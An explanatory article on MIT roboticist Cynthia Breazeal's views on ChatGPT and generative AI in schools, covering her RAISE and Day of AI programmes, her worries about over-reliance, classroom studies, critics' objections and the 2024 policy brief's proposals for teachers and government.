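# Cynthia Breazeal on generative AI and ChatGPT in education

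## Who Cynthia Breazeal is and how she came to speak about ChatGPT in schools

Cynthia Breazeal is a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who directs its initiative on teaching people about artificial intelligence. Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, she has argued that schools should neither ban such tools nor adopt them blindly, and that pupils need to learn how the tools work before relying on them. "The goal isn't to teach kids to rely on AI," she said in an August 2026 announcement by Day of AI (2026), the free school programme her initiative created. She said the goal was for children to understand the technology, question it and make informed decisions about it.

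### What ChatGPT is, and why it can be fluent and wrong

Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer text it is given. ChatGPT, a service from OpenAI, runs on such a model. A user types a question or an instruction, such as "write 500 words on the causes of the First World War", and gets a reply in ordinary prose a few seconds later. That instruction could also be a homework assignment, which is much of the reason schools took notice.

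A language model is first trained to predict text. The developers' software gives the model a passage, withholds what comes next, and has the model compute a probability for every word or piece of a word that might follow. The software then compares these probabilities with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation more probable. Over an enormous number of these adjustments, the model learns grammar, style and many facts, because all of these help predict text. Developers then train it further on sample answers and people's ratings of its replies, so that it answers questions rather than just continuing text. To write a reply, the model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, selects one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the process.

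That loop does not check whether a sentence is true. True sentences are often likely ones, so the model will usually get the capital of France right. But if a pupil asks for a scholarly article on an obscure subject, the most likely continuation is text that looks like a reference, with a believable surname, a journal and a year, and the article may not exist. WIRED's *ChatGPT Has Entered the Classroom* (2023) described the program as "a statistical machine that can regurgitate or create falsehoods". Newer versions can search the web and work through a problem before replying, and they make fewer such mistakes, but a pupil still cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one by how well it reads.

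### From social robots to AI literacy

Breazeal came to the subject through robotics. In *AI Literacy for All with Prof. Cynthia Breazeal*, a spring 2022 episode of MIT OpenCourseWare's Chalk Radio podcast, she said her interest began when she was ten and saw *Star Wars*, in which the robots had friendships and a mission. As a doctoral student at MIT in the 1990s, she built Kismet, a robot head that responded to people by moving its ears, eyebrows and lips. She helped found the field of social robotics, which studies machines that people interact with socially. In 2012 she co-founded a company to sell Jibo, a small companion robot for the home. The company had closed by the time Wessling (2022) wrote *Cynthia Breazeal named dean of digital learning at MIT*, but MIT still uses the robot as a research platform.

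That career gave her long experience of how people respond to machines that talk to them, which is relevant to schoolchildren's use of chatbots. Her standing on ChatGPT in schools comes from her robot research and the teaching programme she has led since 2021, not from building large language models.

That programme is RAISE (Responsible AI for Social Empowerment and Education). MIT announced it in May 2021 with Breazeal as director, and MIT News' *Helping students of all ages flourish in the era of artificial intelligence* described its structure. The MIT Media Lab hosts it in collaboration with the university's college of computing and MIT Open Learning, which handles online and digital teaching. Her co-directors were Hal Abelson, a computer scientist who founded App Inventor, a tool beginners use to make phone apps; Eric Klopfer, who runs MIT's teacher education programme; and Hae Won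 Park, a Media Lab researcher. MIT RAISE now lists Abelson and Klopfer as co-directors.

From the start, RAISE's work was to teach people about AI, from pre-school children to adult workers, and to build AI that helps people learn other things, such as reading. Breazeal therefore speaks about AI in classrooms as someone whose own group makes some of it. At the launch, she spoke mainly about teaching people about AI. "Being digitally literate is no longer enough," she said. "People need to be AI-literate." AI literacy here means being able to understand AI's role in one's life, judge its benefits and harms, and use it productively. She complained that anyone who wanted to make something with AI more or less needed a computer science degree.

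In February 2022 she also became MIT's dean for digital learning, the title many later reports give her. According to MIT News' *Cynthia Breazeal named dean for digital learning at MIT*, the post put her in charge of several business and research units, including RAISE. Much of the work concerned professional courses and corporate education rather than primary schools.

She no longer holds that post. MIT RAISE's *RAISE director Cynthia Breazeal named by TIME* (2025) still gave her the title on 28 August 2025. Boston Global Forum's *Cynthia Breazeal* (2026), a profile for a conference on 1 May 2026, lists her as a former dean, so she probably left between those dates. *MIT announces the MIT for America initiative* (Dizikes, 2026) gives her current titles as professor of media arts and sciences, Benesse Professor of Research in Education, and faculty co-director, with Klopfer, of a national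 programme for science and technology education that MIT launched in October 2026. She also still directs RAISE and the Media Lab's Personal Robots group. Some pages still use the old title, including the undated biography on MIT Media Lab's *Cynthia Breazeal*.

### What she said before ChatGPT

The Chalk Radio interview is useful because it predates ChatGPT by about half a year. The host, Sarah Hansen, played a recording of her child asking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for its favourite colour. Alexa answered "ultraviolet" and immediately offered a personal voice profile. When the child said "Alexa, off", it asked whether to create a profile with the name "Off".

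Breazeal responded that children now grow up always having been able to talk to machines. But she quickly turned to AI that children do not notice, the social media software that learns a user's preferences and recommends an ever narrower range of things, or whatever is most upsetting, because upsetting things hold attention and get shared. She wanted children to understand "what's under the hood" and how the software might shape their attitudes and behaviour, and to ask about the people behind it, "Who's doing it and why?"

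Her remedy was to give pupils the role of designer. Children who have to decide what a system is for, and whom it might hurt, pay a different kind of attention from those who only use it, and they come away thinking that people can change these systems. She told MIT OpenCourseWare about students who thought AI was irrelevant to them because they wanted to be photographers, until a course on AI and creativity persuaded them that they could use it in their work. The lessons were for any teacher, and she stressed that they were not a computer science course.

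Breazeal said that how best to teach children of different ages about AI was "an open question still", as was how to prepare teachers who had never studied it. But she was certain that "we will never get rid of human teachers." She thought that an adult who gives up time to teach a child shows the child that he or she matters, and that a machine cannot take over that part of the job.

The first Day of AI brought these ideas into classrooms on 13 May 2022. RAISE had been developing the programme since June 2021 with i2 Learning, an organisation that trains teachers, and offered short lessons for pupils aged about eight and up. MIT News' *Inaugural Day of AI brings new digital literacy to classrooms worldwide* reported on fifth- and sixth-graders from a Boston school who presented their projects. One group showed that Quick, Draw!, a Google program that guesses what a user is sketching, recognised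 spotted cows more readily than plain ones because most of the cow drawings it had learned from had spots. Another group found that the game platform Roblox recommended characters' clothes based on the gender the user had entered, and proposed opening the whole wardrobe to everyone. Breazeal told the pupils that as they grew up they would "have a voice in our democracy" and would use it to say how they wanted to see AI used.

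The 2022 lessons already covered generative AI. Pupils learned about deepfakes (realistic but fake images, video or sound) and generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes images, a second tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve by competing. But few pupils had a program at home that would write their essays.

### What the release of ChatGPT changed

Breazeal and three MIT colleagues, including Klopfer and Reich, later wrote in a paper that a Silicon Valley company had launched "an invention that could complete students' homework for them". They wrote that educators' reactions ranged from enthusiasm to fatigue and bitterness, and that many felt some of both.

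Schools' first decisions were just as mixed. Fortune (2023) reported that one Texas school blocked ChatGPT for pupils but not for teachers, one of whom was using it to find real-world examples for sixth-grade mathematics. New York City banned it from its public schools and then lifted the ban; MIT Media Lab's *Day of AI 2023* listed that news among the press coverage around the second Day of AI, on 18 May 2023. Teachers also seem to have been more likely than students to use ChatGPT. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is going to change education, not destroy it* (2023) cited a survey of 1,002 teachers and 1,000 students aged 12 to 17, which the Walton Family Foundation commissioned that February. More than half the teachers had used ChatGPT, compared with a third of the students. Some students may not have admitted using a tool associated with cheating, so the true gap could be smaller.

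RAISE was in a good position to respond because it already had a programme, a network of teachers and a way of teaching the subject. It added a lesson, "ChatGPT in School", which became one of two suggested starting points for the curriculum, alongside "What is AI?", according to THE Journal's *Day of AI K–12 Curriculum Freely Available Online Anytime* (2023). (K–12 is American schooling from kindergarten to the end of high school, roughly ages 5 to 18.) Daniella DiPaola, an MIT doctoral student who helped to write the curriculum, told Education Week's *‘Day of AI’ Spurs Classroom Discussions on Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that it weaves ethical, social and policy questions through the technical explanations. Breazeal had described nearly the same approach in 2021. In 2023 she told The New York Times, as quoted by MIT News, that students should become "informed, responsible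 users and informed, responsible designers" of these technologies.

Breazeal's existing philosophy still applied to ChatGPT, but the problem had changed. In early 2022 she was mostly worried about AI that influenced children without their noticing. Pupils use ChatGPT on purpose, often to do work that teachers set to help them learn. Understanding how AI works helps with both problems. Whether it also helps a fourteen-year-old decide not to hand an essay over to ChatGPT is a harder question, which her 2022 arguments did not need to address.

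The main events since then run as follows:

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 29 March 2023: RAISE's first ChatGPT lessons reach teachers through a mailing-list announcement by Ali (2023), in *MIT RAISE Curriculum*.
- 2024: Klopfer, Reich, Abelson and Breazeal publish their paper on generative AI and schools. RAISE's policy brief dates from the same year.
- August 2024: Day of AI leaves MIT and becomes an independent non-profit.
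- 28 August 2025: TIME magazine names Breazeal among its 100 most influential people in AI.
- 26 March 2026: the Computer Science Teachers Association releases a podcast interview with her, CSTA's *One Voice in CS* (2026).
- 19 August 2026: Day of AI launches a grade-by-grade curriculum that runs from pre-school to the end of high school.

Day of AI separated from RAISE in August 2024. According to Day of AI's *Our Story*, demand had outgrown what a university research group could serve, and the new organisation took on further work, such as helping schools write AI policies. Day of AI's *About Us* lists Breazeal, Abelson and Klopfer as advisors and Jeffrey Riley as executive director. The two bodies still work closely together, and reports often blur the distinction between them. As late as September 2026, MIT News' *School districts, slowly, build guidance around AI learning in classrooms*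 described Day of AI as a RAISE programme.

### Whose words they are

Not everything that comes out of RAISE can be credited to Breazeal. The record consists of three kinds of source, which are not equally good evidence of what she thinks.

Breazeal's own words in interviews, talks and press quotations are the safest guide to her views, though many are short and those in press releases have probably passed through a communications office. The texts she co-wrote are longer and more careful. She put her name to all of the paper with Klopfer, Reich and Abelson, but readers can't tell which of the four first held a given view or how much she compromised to reach agreement. Lessons and guidance that RAISE or Day of AI published without her as a named author show what her initiative teaches. She may well agree with every line, but people such as DiPaola did the writing, and since August 2024 the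 Day of AI materials have come from an organisation that she advises but does not run.

A few items that look like her own words are not quite that. The written summary of the 2026 podcast is CSTA's paraphrase of a 38-minute conversation. The Boston Global Forum profile puts several polished aphorisms about living with AI in quotation marks, with no indication of where or when she said them.

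## What she thinks language models offer students and what she fears

Breazeal gave the fullest account of her worries in a June 2025 interview on the podcast Pioneers of AI, titled *How to build robots that can live alongside us*. The host, Rana el Kaliouby, develops emotionally intelligent software and had worked with her at MIT. They talked mostly about robots, but near the end el Kaliouby asked what it means to be human as AI becomes more conversational and creative, and Breazeal warned about misplaced trust.

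### Why people trust a fluent machine too much

When someone can talk sensibly about a subject or do some mathematics, people assume that person knows a good deal besides, and they are generally right. Breazeal thinks people make the same assumption about AI, where it can fail. For example, a pupil who gets a clear explanation of photosynthesis from a chatbot may go on to trust what it writes about the history of her small town, though the model may have been trained on very little text about the town.

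Breazeal likes to say that AI systems "sort of mimic human intelligence", and she told el Kaliouby that the "sort of" is the important part. The output resembles a person's, but the models "are not human at all in how they generate their outputs". Readers, she said, "ascribe the meaning" to the text themselves and then credit the machine with having understood it.

Breazeal then turned to over-reliance, which means trusting an AI system's output, or handing it one's own work or decisions, more than is warranted. She feared that people would credit these systems with so much that they would give up their own autonomy and authority. "We gotta be calling the shots as human beings," she said. In the same answer, she called AI "super useful to us as a tool".

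The argument combines a claim about people with a claim about machines, and the claim about people has decent support. Breazeal told Pioneers of AI that in the 1990s people treated even simple six-legged robots, modelled on insects, as living things with minds. The news site Axios described a small 2024 study in which children aged three to six were more likely to trust a robot than a human, even when the robot had proved less reliable. The study involved robots and very young children, so it is weak evidence about teenagers using a chatbot. But it suggests that children don't always trust a machine less after seeing it make mistakes.

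### Influence through social and emotional channels

Her second worry is that conversational systems can manipulate people through "social emotional channels" without their noticing. This differs from trusting a chatbot's facts too much, because a pupil who knows that chatbots get things wrong may still be swayed by one that is friendly, patient and always available.

She had made a similar point in the January/February 2024 issue of the magazine Success. She said Alexa and ChatGPT present themselves as "a social 'other'" rather than as tools, and people respond with much of the psychology they use on each other. She added that neither product really knew its users, because Alexa handled one request at a time and ChatGPT one session at a time. ChatGPT has since gained a memory of earlier conversations, which makes her worry more pressing.

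Her own research shows how strong the effect can be. Her group put Jibo, a small home robot, in MIT dormitories as a wellness coach. It led students through standard positive psychology exercises, such as thinking of three good things in their lives. During the pandemic, the group sent Jibos to homes across the country and compared a version that behaved like a conventional coach with one that behaved like a companion and did the activities with the user. Breazeal told Pioneers of AI that the companion version produced better and longer-lasting results, though she gave no figures. A warmer manner can therefore help people who need support, but it also gives a machine more influence over people, whatever its maker wants to use that influence for.

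Jibo was also her example of how to limit such influence. If someone asked it about religion, or another subject that "a robot frankly has no business answering", it would reply that it was just a robot and suggest talking to another person. She had described the same design to MIT OpenCourseWare in 2022, explaining that "people need people".

But boundaries like these did not prevent attachment. El Kaliouby said her son, then about six or seven, was in tears when Jibo was due to go offline. Such boundaries are also harder to build into ChatGPT. Breazeal's team could decide in advance which subjects a home robot should avoid, but people ask a general-purpose chatbot about everything. A company that wants them to keep coming back also has less reason to send them elsewhere.

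Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who studies people's relationships with technology, would go further. At an October 2026 panel on AI toys, she said that the "use of the first person in chatbots has got to go" (Daniel, 2026, *Children, AI, and chatbots*). That would rule out Jibo's "I'm just a robot". There is little evidence to decide between the two approaches. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes data on what happens when children form relationships with AI as scarce.

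### What pupils and teachers could gain

Many of Breazeal's hopes involve children making things. RAISE's tools include App Inventor, which lets pupils build working AI phone apps that other people can use. She described a "low floor", meaning beginners can start easily, and a high ceiling for those who want to go further.

Her reason is partly emotional. She told Pioneers of AI that as a child she was uncertain about her future but not scared of it, whereas many children today are scared. She thinks that making something that helps others now, without waiting for adults to do it, gives children hope and motivates them to learn. RAISE calls this principle computational action.

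She was more guarded about art. In June 2025 pupils from two Boston high schools showed self-portraits they had made with generative AI at the city's Museum of Fine Arts, as MIT RAISE (2025) reported. Opening the event, Breazeal said that "in the creative arts, AI has been both positive and not so positive". New and experienced artists had found new ways to express themselves, but often on platforms trained on other artists' copyrighted work. Unlike over-reliance, this problem remains even when pupils understand how an image generator works, because they are still using a product built from other people's pictures. One pupil at the event had decided not to use generative tools because of the energy and water that data centres consume.

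For younger children, her main example is Tega, a robot her group built as a practice partner. Children who cannot yet read or type cannot use an ordinary chatbot. In the United States, children from poorer families also start kindergarten less prepared than children from richer ones. Tega told stories and played educational games with children. The group designed it to act like another learner so teachers would not feel it was competing with them. Breazeal compared it to a dog that had become very smart.

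Breazeal said that children could make mistakes in front of Tega without embarrassment, and that the robot improved both their engagement and their learning. Her group also studied whether Tega might confuse children about friendship, and she reported that they knew it was not like their human friends. These results do not necessarily apply to a chatbot on a school laptop, because Tega is older than ChatGPT and its designers chose its role and activities with small children in mind. Breazeal said generative AI is only "a piece" of the system in her robots.

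Breazeal also hopes AI can help where there are too few people. In a webinar summarised in Rawding's *What you need to know about living with AI*, she named education, health and ageing as the big opportunities because "we don't have enough human professionals to meet the human demand". She told Success that the pandemic had shown teachers and existing staff could not meet children's needs alone. This is in slight tension with her insistence that machines will never replace teachers, since a school short of money could easily treat such a tool as a reason to leave posts empty.

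The idea that AI saves teachers time comes more from her colleagues than from her. *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (DiPaola, Salazar-Gómez and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief she co-wrote, gives automated grading as an example. The general idea has some experimental support. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* (Barnard, Fesler and Loeb) describes a 2024 randomised trial in which teachers with access to ChatGPT spent less time preparing lessons, and outside reviewers rated their materials about as good as those of teachers without it. Pupils benefit only if teachers spend the saved time on something useful, such as individual help.

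Breazeal calls her overall attitude "eyes-wide-open optimism". TIME magazine used the phrase in its 2025 profile of her, which MIT RAISE (2025) reproduced. The phrase means appreciating what AI can do while understanding its social effects and limits, which in her experience children often grasp intuitively. She expects good results if people design these systems well, and she wants children to learn enough to help design them.

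### What the 2024 policy brief adds

The brief contains a table of potential benefits and harms that covers more ground than Breazeal's interviews do. It has six authors, including Breazeal, and they use "AI" broadly, to include such things as programs that predict which pupils will drop out. The benefits they list are:

- greater learning gains through personalised teaching
- support for what teachers already do
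- more creative learning, designing and making
- easier access to advanced knowledge

They list six harms: loss of privacy, bias, wider inequality between school districts, weaker basic skills, AI that may favour certain ways of learning or certain abilities, and inaccurate, inappropriate or harmful output. The last is close to Breazeal's own main worry.

To illustrate the risk to privacy, DiPaola and colleagues imagine an AI tutor from a large technology company that records a child's whole history with it to teach the child better. The company then sells the information to a toy advertiser. Schools cannot easily offer personalised teaching without this risk, because the teaching depends on such records.

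Breazeal mentioned bias only briefly to Pioneers of AI, but the Boston art project produced clear examples of it. Safinah Ali, who led work on its curriculum, found that prompts for a picture of a "teacher" almost always produced a man, and prompts for a "hungry child" a child from South Asia.

Breazeal and her co-authors worry that only wealthy districts will be able to afford suitable AI, and that poorer ones will become "guinea pigs" for donated systems that nobody has tested properly.

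The last harm, that AI may "undermine the development of basic skills such as writing", matters most for the over-reliance argument. In the interview Breazeal mainly described people who trust AI because they misunderstand it. But a pupil can understand a language model well, get an accurate essay from it and still not learn to write. This harm will not go away as models improve, because it does not depend on their making mistakes.

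### Her remark about reasoning, and what has happened since

In the same interview, which Pioneers of AI released on 11 June 2025, Breazeal said she was "not gonna ascribe true reasoning" or planning to these systems "at all yet". The remark was already open to dispute, because AI companies were by then selling models that work through a problem in many written steps before they answer.

It is much harder to defend now. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of what computers can efficiently approximate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that month in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry and optimisation.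 The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts described it in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

A system that finds a long, valid and original argument is reasoning in any sense that matters to a school. It is also planning, since it must choose intermediate goals and drop approaches that fail. Someone could still hold that "true" reasoning requires conscious understanding, and the proofs do not settle that. But then the claim would no longer help a pupil much in judging whether an answer is right. Breazeal did say "yet" and added that researchers were working on the problem, so she left room to change her mind.

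Most of her argument does not depend on the remark. People still infer broad ability from one impressive performance, and the proofs may even encourage them to. AI's abilities are also still uneven. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) describes a trainer in South Carolina who, in August 2026, asked an AI tool for a world map. The map labelled Egypt "Sopth" and spelled Mali "Mail". This tool was presumably not the system that proved the conjecture, so the comparison shows only that AI products vary widely. A pupil who has heard that "AI" solves famous problems may not distinguish between them.

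The way mathematicians checked the results also supports her advice to keep humans in charge. Both results came with versions for Lean, a program that mechanically checks each step of a proof, so nobody had to judge them by how convincing they sounded. A fourteen-year-old has no such tool for checking a chatbot's account of the causes of the First World War, and has to compare it with other sources, which takes some of the knowledge the homework was supposed to build.

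As models become more accurate, it becomes reasonable to rely on them for more things, which weakens the argument that people should keep authority because the machine does not understand. The case for limits in school then depends less on the models' errors and more on what pupils fail to learn when a machine does the work.

### What controlled studies have found

Barnard and colleagues cite a nationally representative 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND in which 54% of American middle and high school students said they used AI for schoolwork. Good evidence about the effects is scarce. A 2026 review that Barnard and colleagues draw on found more than 800 relevant papers but only 20 strong studies of cause and effect, none of which tested a tool for pupils in American K-12 schools.

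The most useful trial for Breazeal's argument is one that Bastani and colleagues published in 2025. They randomly assigned high school students to practise mathematics in one of three ways: with a general-purpose chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints and guided their reasoning, or with no AI. All of them then took a closed-book exam without AI. Barnard and colleagues give the results as follows:

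| Students practised with | Practice problems, compared with no AI | Exam, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot | Better | Worse |
| Tutoring version with hints | Better | No difference |

The chatbot group did better while they had help and worse once it was gone. This is the loss of basic skills that the policy brief warned about, and the evidence is good because the trial assigned the tools at random. The tutoring version avoided the harm, which supports Breazeal's view that design matters. But it did not raise exam results either, so the trial gives no reason to expect pupils to learn more from a well-designed chatbot than from ordinary practice.

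Other studies are more encouraging. In a 2025 experiment that Barnard and colleagues also describe, students with an AI tutor learned more than students with only textbooks, although those with unrestricted access to the AI spent less of their fixed study time reading. Most research of this kind measures results during the activity or shortly afterwards, so it cannot show how several years of using chatbots affects a child's education.

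### Dana Suskind's objection

Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and paediatrics at the University of Chicago, thinks the problem is more fundamental than design. "AI use will not lead to critical thinking," she told The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation. She said it will not lead to creativity, curiosity or deep connection with other people either. She thinks all of these require "human presence, messy interaction and productive struggles", and that AI offers the opposite.

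Suskind argues that children learn from friction. A child who argues with a friend and then makes up learns to compromise, but an AI companion that always defers doesn't give that practice. On the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, she used the term "artificial attachment" for her concern that children who grow up with perfectly responsive machines will expect people to be the same. Her argument is mainly about the early years, when the brain develops fastest, so it applies more directly to young children using Tega than to a sixteen-year-old using ChatGPT for homework.

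Breazeal's work offers an answer to Suskind, though Suskind was not replying to her. It suggests that AI should supplement people rather than stand in for them. Tega was a practice partner in a classroom that still had a teacher, and Jibo sent its users to other people. According to CSTA's 2026 summary of her view, AI should empower humans rather than replace them, and students still need to learn to code, think critically and work together. Suskind accepts some of this. She told Big Brains that technology should enhance human connection, and The Hechinger Report noted that in her book *Human Raised* she praises robots that listen to children read, which children find less stressful. Breazeal said something very similar about Tega.

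Breazeal and Suskind differ more over what is likely to happen in practice. In Axios' *Human attention is childhood's next digital divide* (2026), Suskind feared that educational AI would become an "ultra-processed alternative for certain populations", while richer parents could afford more human attention for their children. Breazeal hopes that affordable robots will narrow the gap between rich and poor children. The same robot could lead to either outcome, depending on whether a school uses it in addition to staff or buys it instead of hiring.

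The mathematics trial gives Suskind some support, at least for ordinary chatbots, since pupils who could skip the struggle learned less. The best evidence for Breazeal's answer comes from a randomised study of remote tutoring, which Barnard and colleagues also describe. In that study, the AI suggested to human tutors how to teach. Their students learned more, and the gains were largest for students whose tutors had previously had lower ratings. The AI supplemented people, as Breazeal recommends, but this approach needs human tutors, and the shortage of them is one of her main reasons for wanting AI in education.

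## The rules her initiative proposes for pupils, teachers and governments

A school that shares Breazeal's worry about lost skills still has to tell pupils how they may use chatbots for essays. In its first lessons on ChatGPT, in spring 2023, RAISE left pupils to write that rule themselves.

### What pupils learn, and the policy they write

RAISE designed "ChatGPT in School" for pupils from third grade through high school. It has four lessons, which take at least three hours in total. The two key questions, according to AVID Open Access' *Access Free Day of AI Resources*, are what ChatGPT is and how schools should, or should not, use it. In *Establishing AI Literacy before Adopting AI*, Hollands and Breazeal (2024) list the topics: AI and the creative process, how large language models work, how chatbots differ from search engines, what the models do well and badly, and how schools should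 use them.

The comparison with search engines matters because pupils already knew how to use them. A search engine finds published pages, so a pupil can see who wrote a page and decide whether to trust the author. In early 2023 ChatGPT usually gave no sources for its answers. Many chatbots now add links, so teachers using the 2023 lesson today have to update that part. Pupils still need to open the links to check whether the pages support the answer.

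In one activity, pupils work together on a recommended school policy for using ChatGPT in schoolwork. Hollands and Breazeal give the requirements:

- Pupils, teachers and principals can all understand the policy.
- It is concrete about what will happen.
- It does one thing at a time, if possible.
- Its authors write it down and communicate it clearly.
- It need not mention ChatGPT, but it should affect how people use it.

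The last requirement gives pupils more options than banning ChatGPT or allowing it. For example, a school could require pupils to explain their argument to a classmate before they start writing. That rule does not mention AI, but it makes a chatbot's finished essay less useful to a pupil who has not thought about the subject.

A Maryland teacher shared one answer from a ninth-grade class of 15- and 16-year-olds. The pupil proposed adding AI tools to the school's acceptable use policy. Pupils could use them for outlines, feedback on their earlier work, and inspiration when stuck. They could not use AI to write a whole essay, or copy "AI ideas that are not their own".

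This is easy to understand, but it covers several things at once and does not say what happens to a pupil who breaks the rule. It also contradicts itself a little, because it seems both to allow and to forbid a stuck pupil to ask ChatGPT for inspiration, which gives them an idea that is not their own. Outlines are a problem too, because deciding what to argue, and in what order, is much of what an essay is supposed to teach. Arguing about such cases is presumably the point of the exercise. The teacher chose to share this answer, so it may be better than most.

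On the 2023 Day of AI, a group of Massachusetts pupils debated possible legislation on AI in schools. Marc Aidinoff, a former White House official who worked with them, told Education Week that adults let fear of AI take over, whereas the pupils treated it as "a knowable thing that's complicated".

RAISE later added material for other subjects and for families. MIT RAISE's *2025 Day of AI Impact Report* (2025) describes a new curriculum, "AI & the Creative Arts", which high school students used to make mixed-media animations and portraits. Day of AI and Common Sense Media, which advises families on media and technology, also worked on an AI literacy toolkit for parents and caregivers.

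### The classroom rules and the reasons for them

In March 2024, Klopfer and colleagues, including Breazeal, published their advice to schools in a paper, *Generative AI and K-12 Education: An MIT Perspective*. They followed it with a policy brief later that year. The paper includes a road map for schools, which the newsletter Think Ahead With AI summarises in *Generative AI and K-12 Education*.

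According to that summary, schools should first ask what stays the same. Pupils still need other people, good teaching and basic skills. Schools should then ask what AI makes newly possible or difficult. Teachers and pupils should experiment with the tools, but schools should be sceptical about adopting them and adapt gradually, because the technology will keep changing. Poorer schools need extra money, teaching materials and training, or richer schools will adapt faster.

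The advice to experiment follows from how ChatGPT reached schools. Unlike laptops, which schools decide when to hand out, pupils started using ChatGPT regardless of school policy, so waiting several years for good evidence would not have kept it away from them. One teacher in the summary used AI to start a project on the water cycle, and the pupils created and performed their own song about it.

Reich and Klopfer, two of Breazeal's co-authors, explained their thinking to the writer Nadis in *K–12 education in the era of generative AI*. Reich said banning technology mostly encourages students to find ways around the ban. But he thought teachers could keep a tool away from pupils for a while, as they do with calculators until children are proficient in arithmetic. Klopfer argued that schools are not "walled gardens" and that pupils need to learn to use tools the rest of the world has.

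The calculator comparison is only partly convincing, because a pupil with a calculator must still work out which sum to do, while a language model can do the whole assignment. Reich was aware of this difference. He noted that writing assignments teach students to think, and he worried about technology that lets them skip that thinking.

The July 2024 policy brief turned these ideas into more definite rules. DiPaola and colleagues, again including Breazeal, opposed broad bans on AI. They argued that generative AI can be a creative partner and help students use their time better, and that such tools will be common at work. They therefore wanted schools to teach students when and how to use AI, which will differ by age and subject.

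They made an exception for the years up to third grade, when children are learning to read and write. Children that young should not use AI in ways that interfere with developing their own skills. This would presumably allow Breazeal's robot Tega, which practises stories with young children, but not a program that writes a child's sentences for them.

There is little evidence for setting the cutoff at third grade. In an interview with Demers in *What you need to know about AI in the classroom*, DiPaola asked when students are developed enough as writers for these tools to strengthen their skills rather than weaken them. She said researchers did not know the right time to introduce AI. Fourth-graders and many ninth-graders are still beginners at writing an argument.

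The brief also tells teachers to state clearly when pupils can and cannot use AI for an assignment. Otherwise, a pupil who uses ChatGPT for an outline cannot know whether the teacher will call it cheating. States also disagreed on what counts as plagiarism.

DiPaola and colleagues suggested that teachers not rely on AI detectors, programs that guess whether AI wrote a text, because they have a high rate of false positives. Even if a detector wrongly flagged only 2% of the essays that pupils wrote themselves, a school that checked 1,000 such essays would suspect about 20 innocent pupils, who could not easily prove that they did the work.

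### Courses and workshops for teachers

Because these rules leave so much to teachers' judgement, teachers need to understand the tools. RAISE's shortest training for them is "Generative AI for Educators", a free two-hour online course made with Google. MIT RAISE's *Professional Learning* promises that teachers will learn to save time on everyday tasks, personalise their teaching and make lessons more creative.

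After the course, 77% of survey respondents were confident or very confident that they could use generative AI constructively in their work, up from 41% before it. This large increase reflects how teachers feel, not how well they teach or spot wrong answers. Confidence is also an awkward measure of success here because the initiative's director fears that people trust these systems too much.

RAISE's workshops give teachers more room to question AI than the online course does. They start with a two-hour introduction to how AI works. In one six-hour session, teachers rework their own lesson plans to deal with pupils who use AI to avoid learning. In another, they try out planning tools and consider whether these really save time. The longest workshop takes 30 hours over a week, during which teachers go through Day of AI lessons as if they were pupils. Unlike the online course, which anyone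 can take at any time, the week-long workshop requires schools to spare their teachers.

### Research, audits and money from government

Most of the brief deals with what the US government should do. American states and school districts run the schools, but DiPaola and colleagues argued that many of them lack the expertise to set or enforce technical requirements, especially if a few national companies supply the systems. They asked for federal action in five areas:

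- research on making AI systems safer for children and on how AI affects pupils and teachers, including how to help children whose education it has already harmed
- technical standards for AI in schools, and audits against them
- help with buying AI, so that poorer districts can afford systems that meet the standards
- guidance on using AI in teaching and on training teachers
- guidelines on what pupils should learn about AI, and money for lessons

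The last request came partly from differences between states. West Virginia's guidelines treated AI literacy as part of computer science and technical courses, while North Carolina's spread it across all subjects.

The call for audits is the most demanding of these. An audit is an outside party's test of whether a system is as accurate, fair and private as its maker says. The brief proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, work out what to test and how. States and districts could then decide whether to require audits, and a public or non-profit body would certify the auditors. Companies could not audit systems they build or sell, because they have an interest in the result.

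The authors set out several ways for the government to encourage audits. The strictest would ban states and districts that receive federal funding from buying or using unaudited AI. A milder option would only stop them from spending federal money on it. An even milder one would pay extra to districts that choose audited systems. The authors also considered withholding money from districts that have problems with an unaudited system, but they saw that schools might hide their problems and that the penalty might hit schools already short of funds.

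They did not choose among these options, but they wrote that "Schools should not be using unaudited AI systems." Taken literally, this conflicts with their opposition to broad bans. They acknowledged that an auditing system still had to be developed and that this might be one of the hardest steps. Until it exists, a school that follows this advice can use almost no AI, not even ChatGPT, which RAISE's own lessons discuss. The advice makes more sense as a goal for governments than as a rule for principals to apply now. Auditors would also have to repeat their work often, because companies keep changing their models.

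Parents can question a school about its AI without waiting for official auditors. Andrés Salazar-Gómez, another author, told Demers that parents need no technical knowledge to ask how the AI collects data, how its accuracy and safety have been checked, and whether it has problems with bias.

Under the brief's staffing condition, AI must not displace teachers, and federal agencies could require a school to keep the same number of teaching staff for at least as long as its AI grant lasts. In the interview, DiPaola went further and called giving AI tutors to pupils in understaffed schools "a harmful use of the technology", because she thinks AI should work with teachers. Her position is stricter than that of Breazeal, who hopes AI can help where there are too few professionals. The staffing condition would protect existing jobs during a grant, but it would not fill vacancies or protect jobs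 after the grant ended.

The federal government has since acted on many of the brief's recommendations for AI literacy and teacher training, and on some of those for research. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, which created a White House task force and a national AI competition for students. It also directed the Department of Education to prioritize AI in its grants for teacher training, and the National Science Foundation to prioritize research on AI in education.

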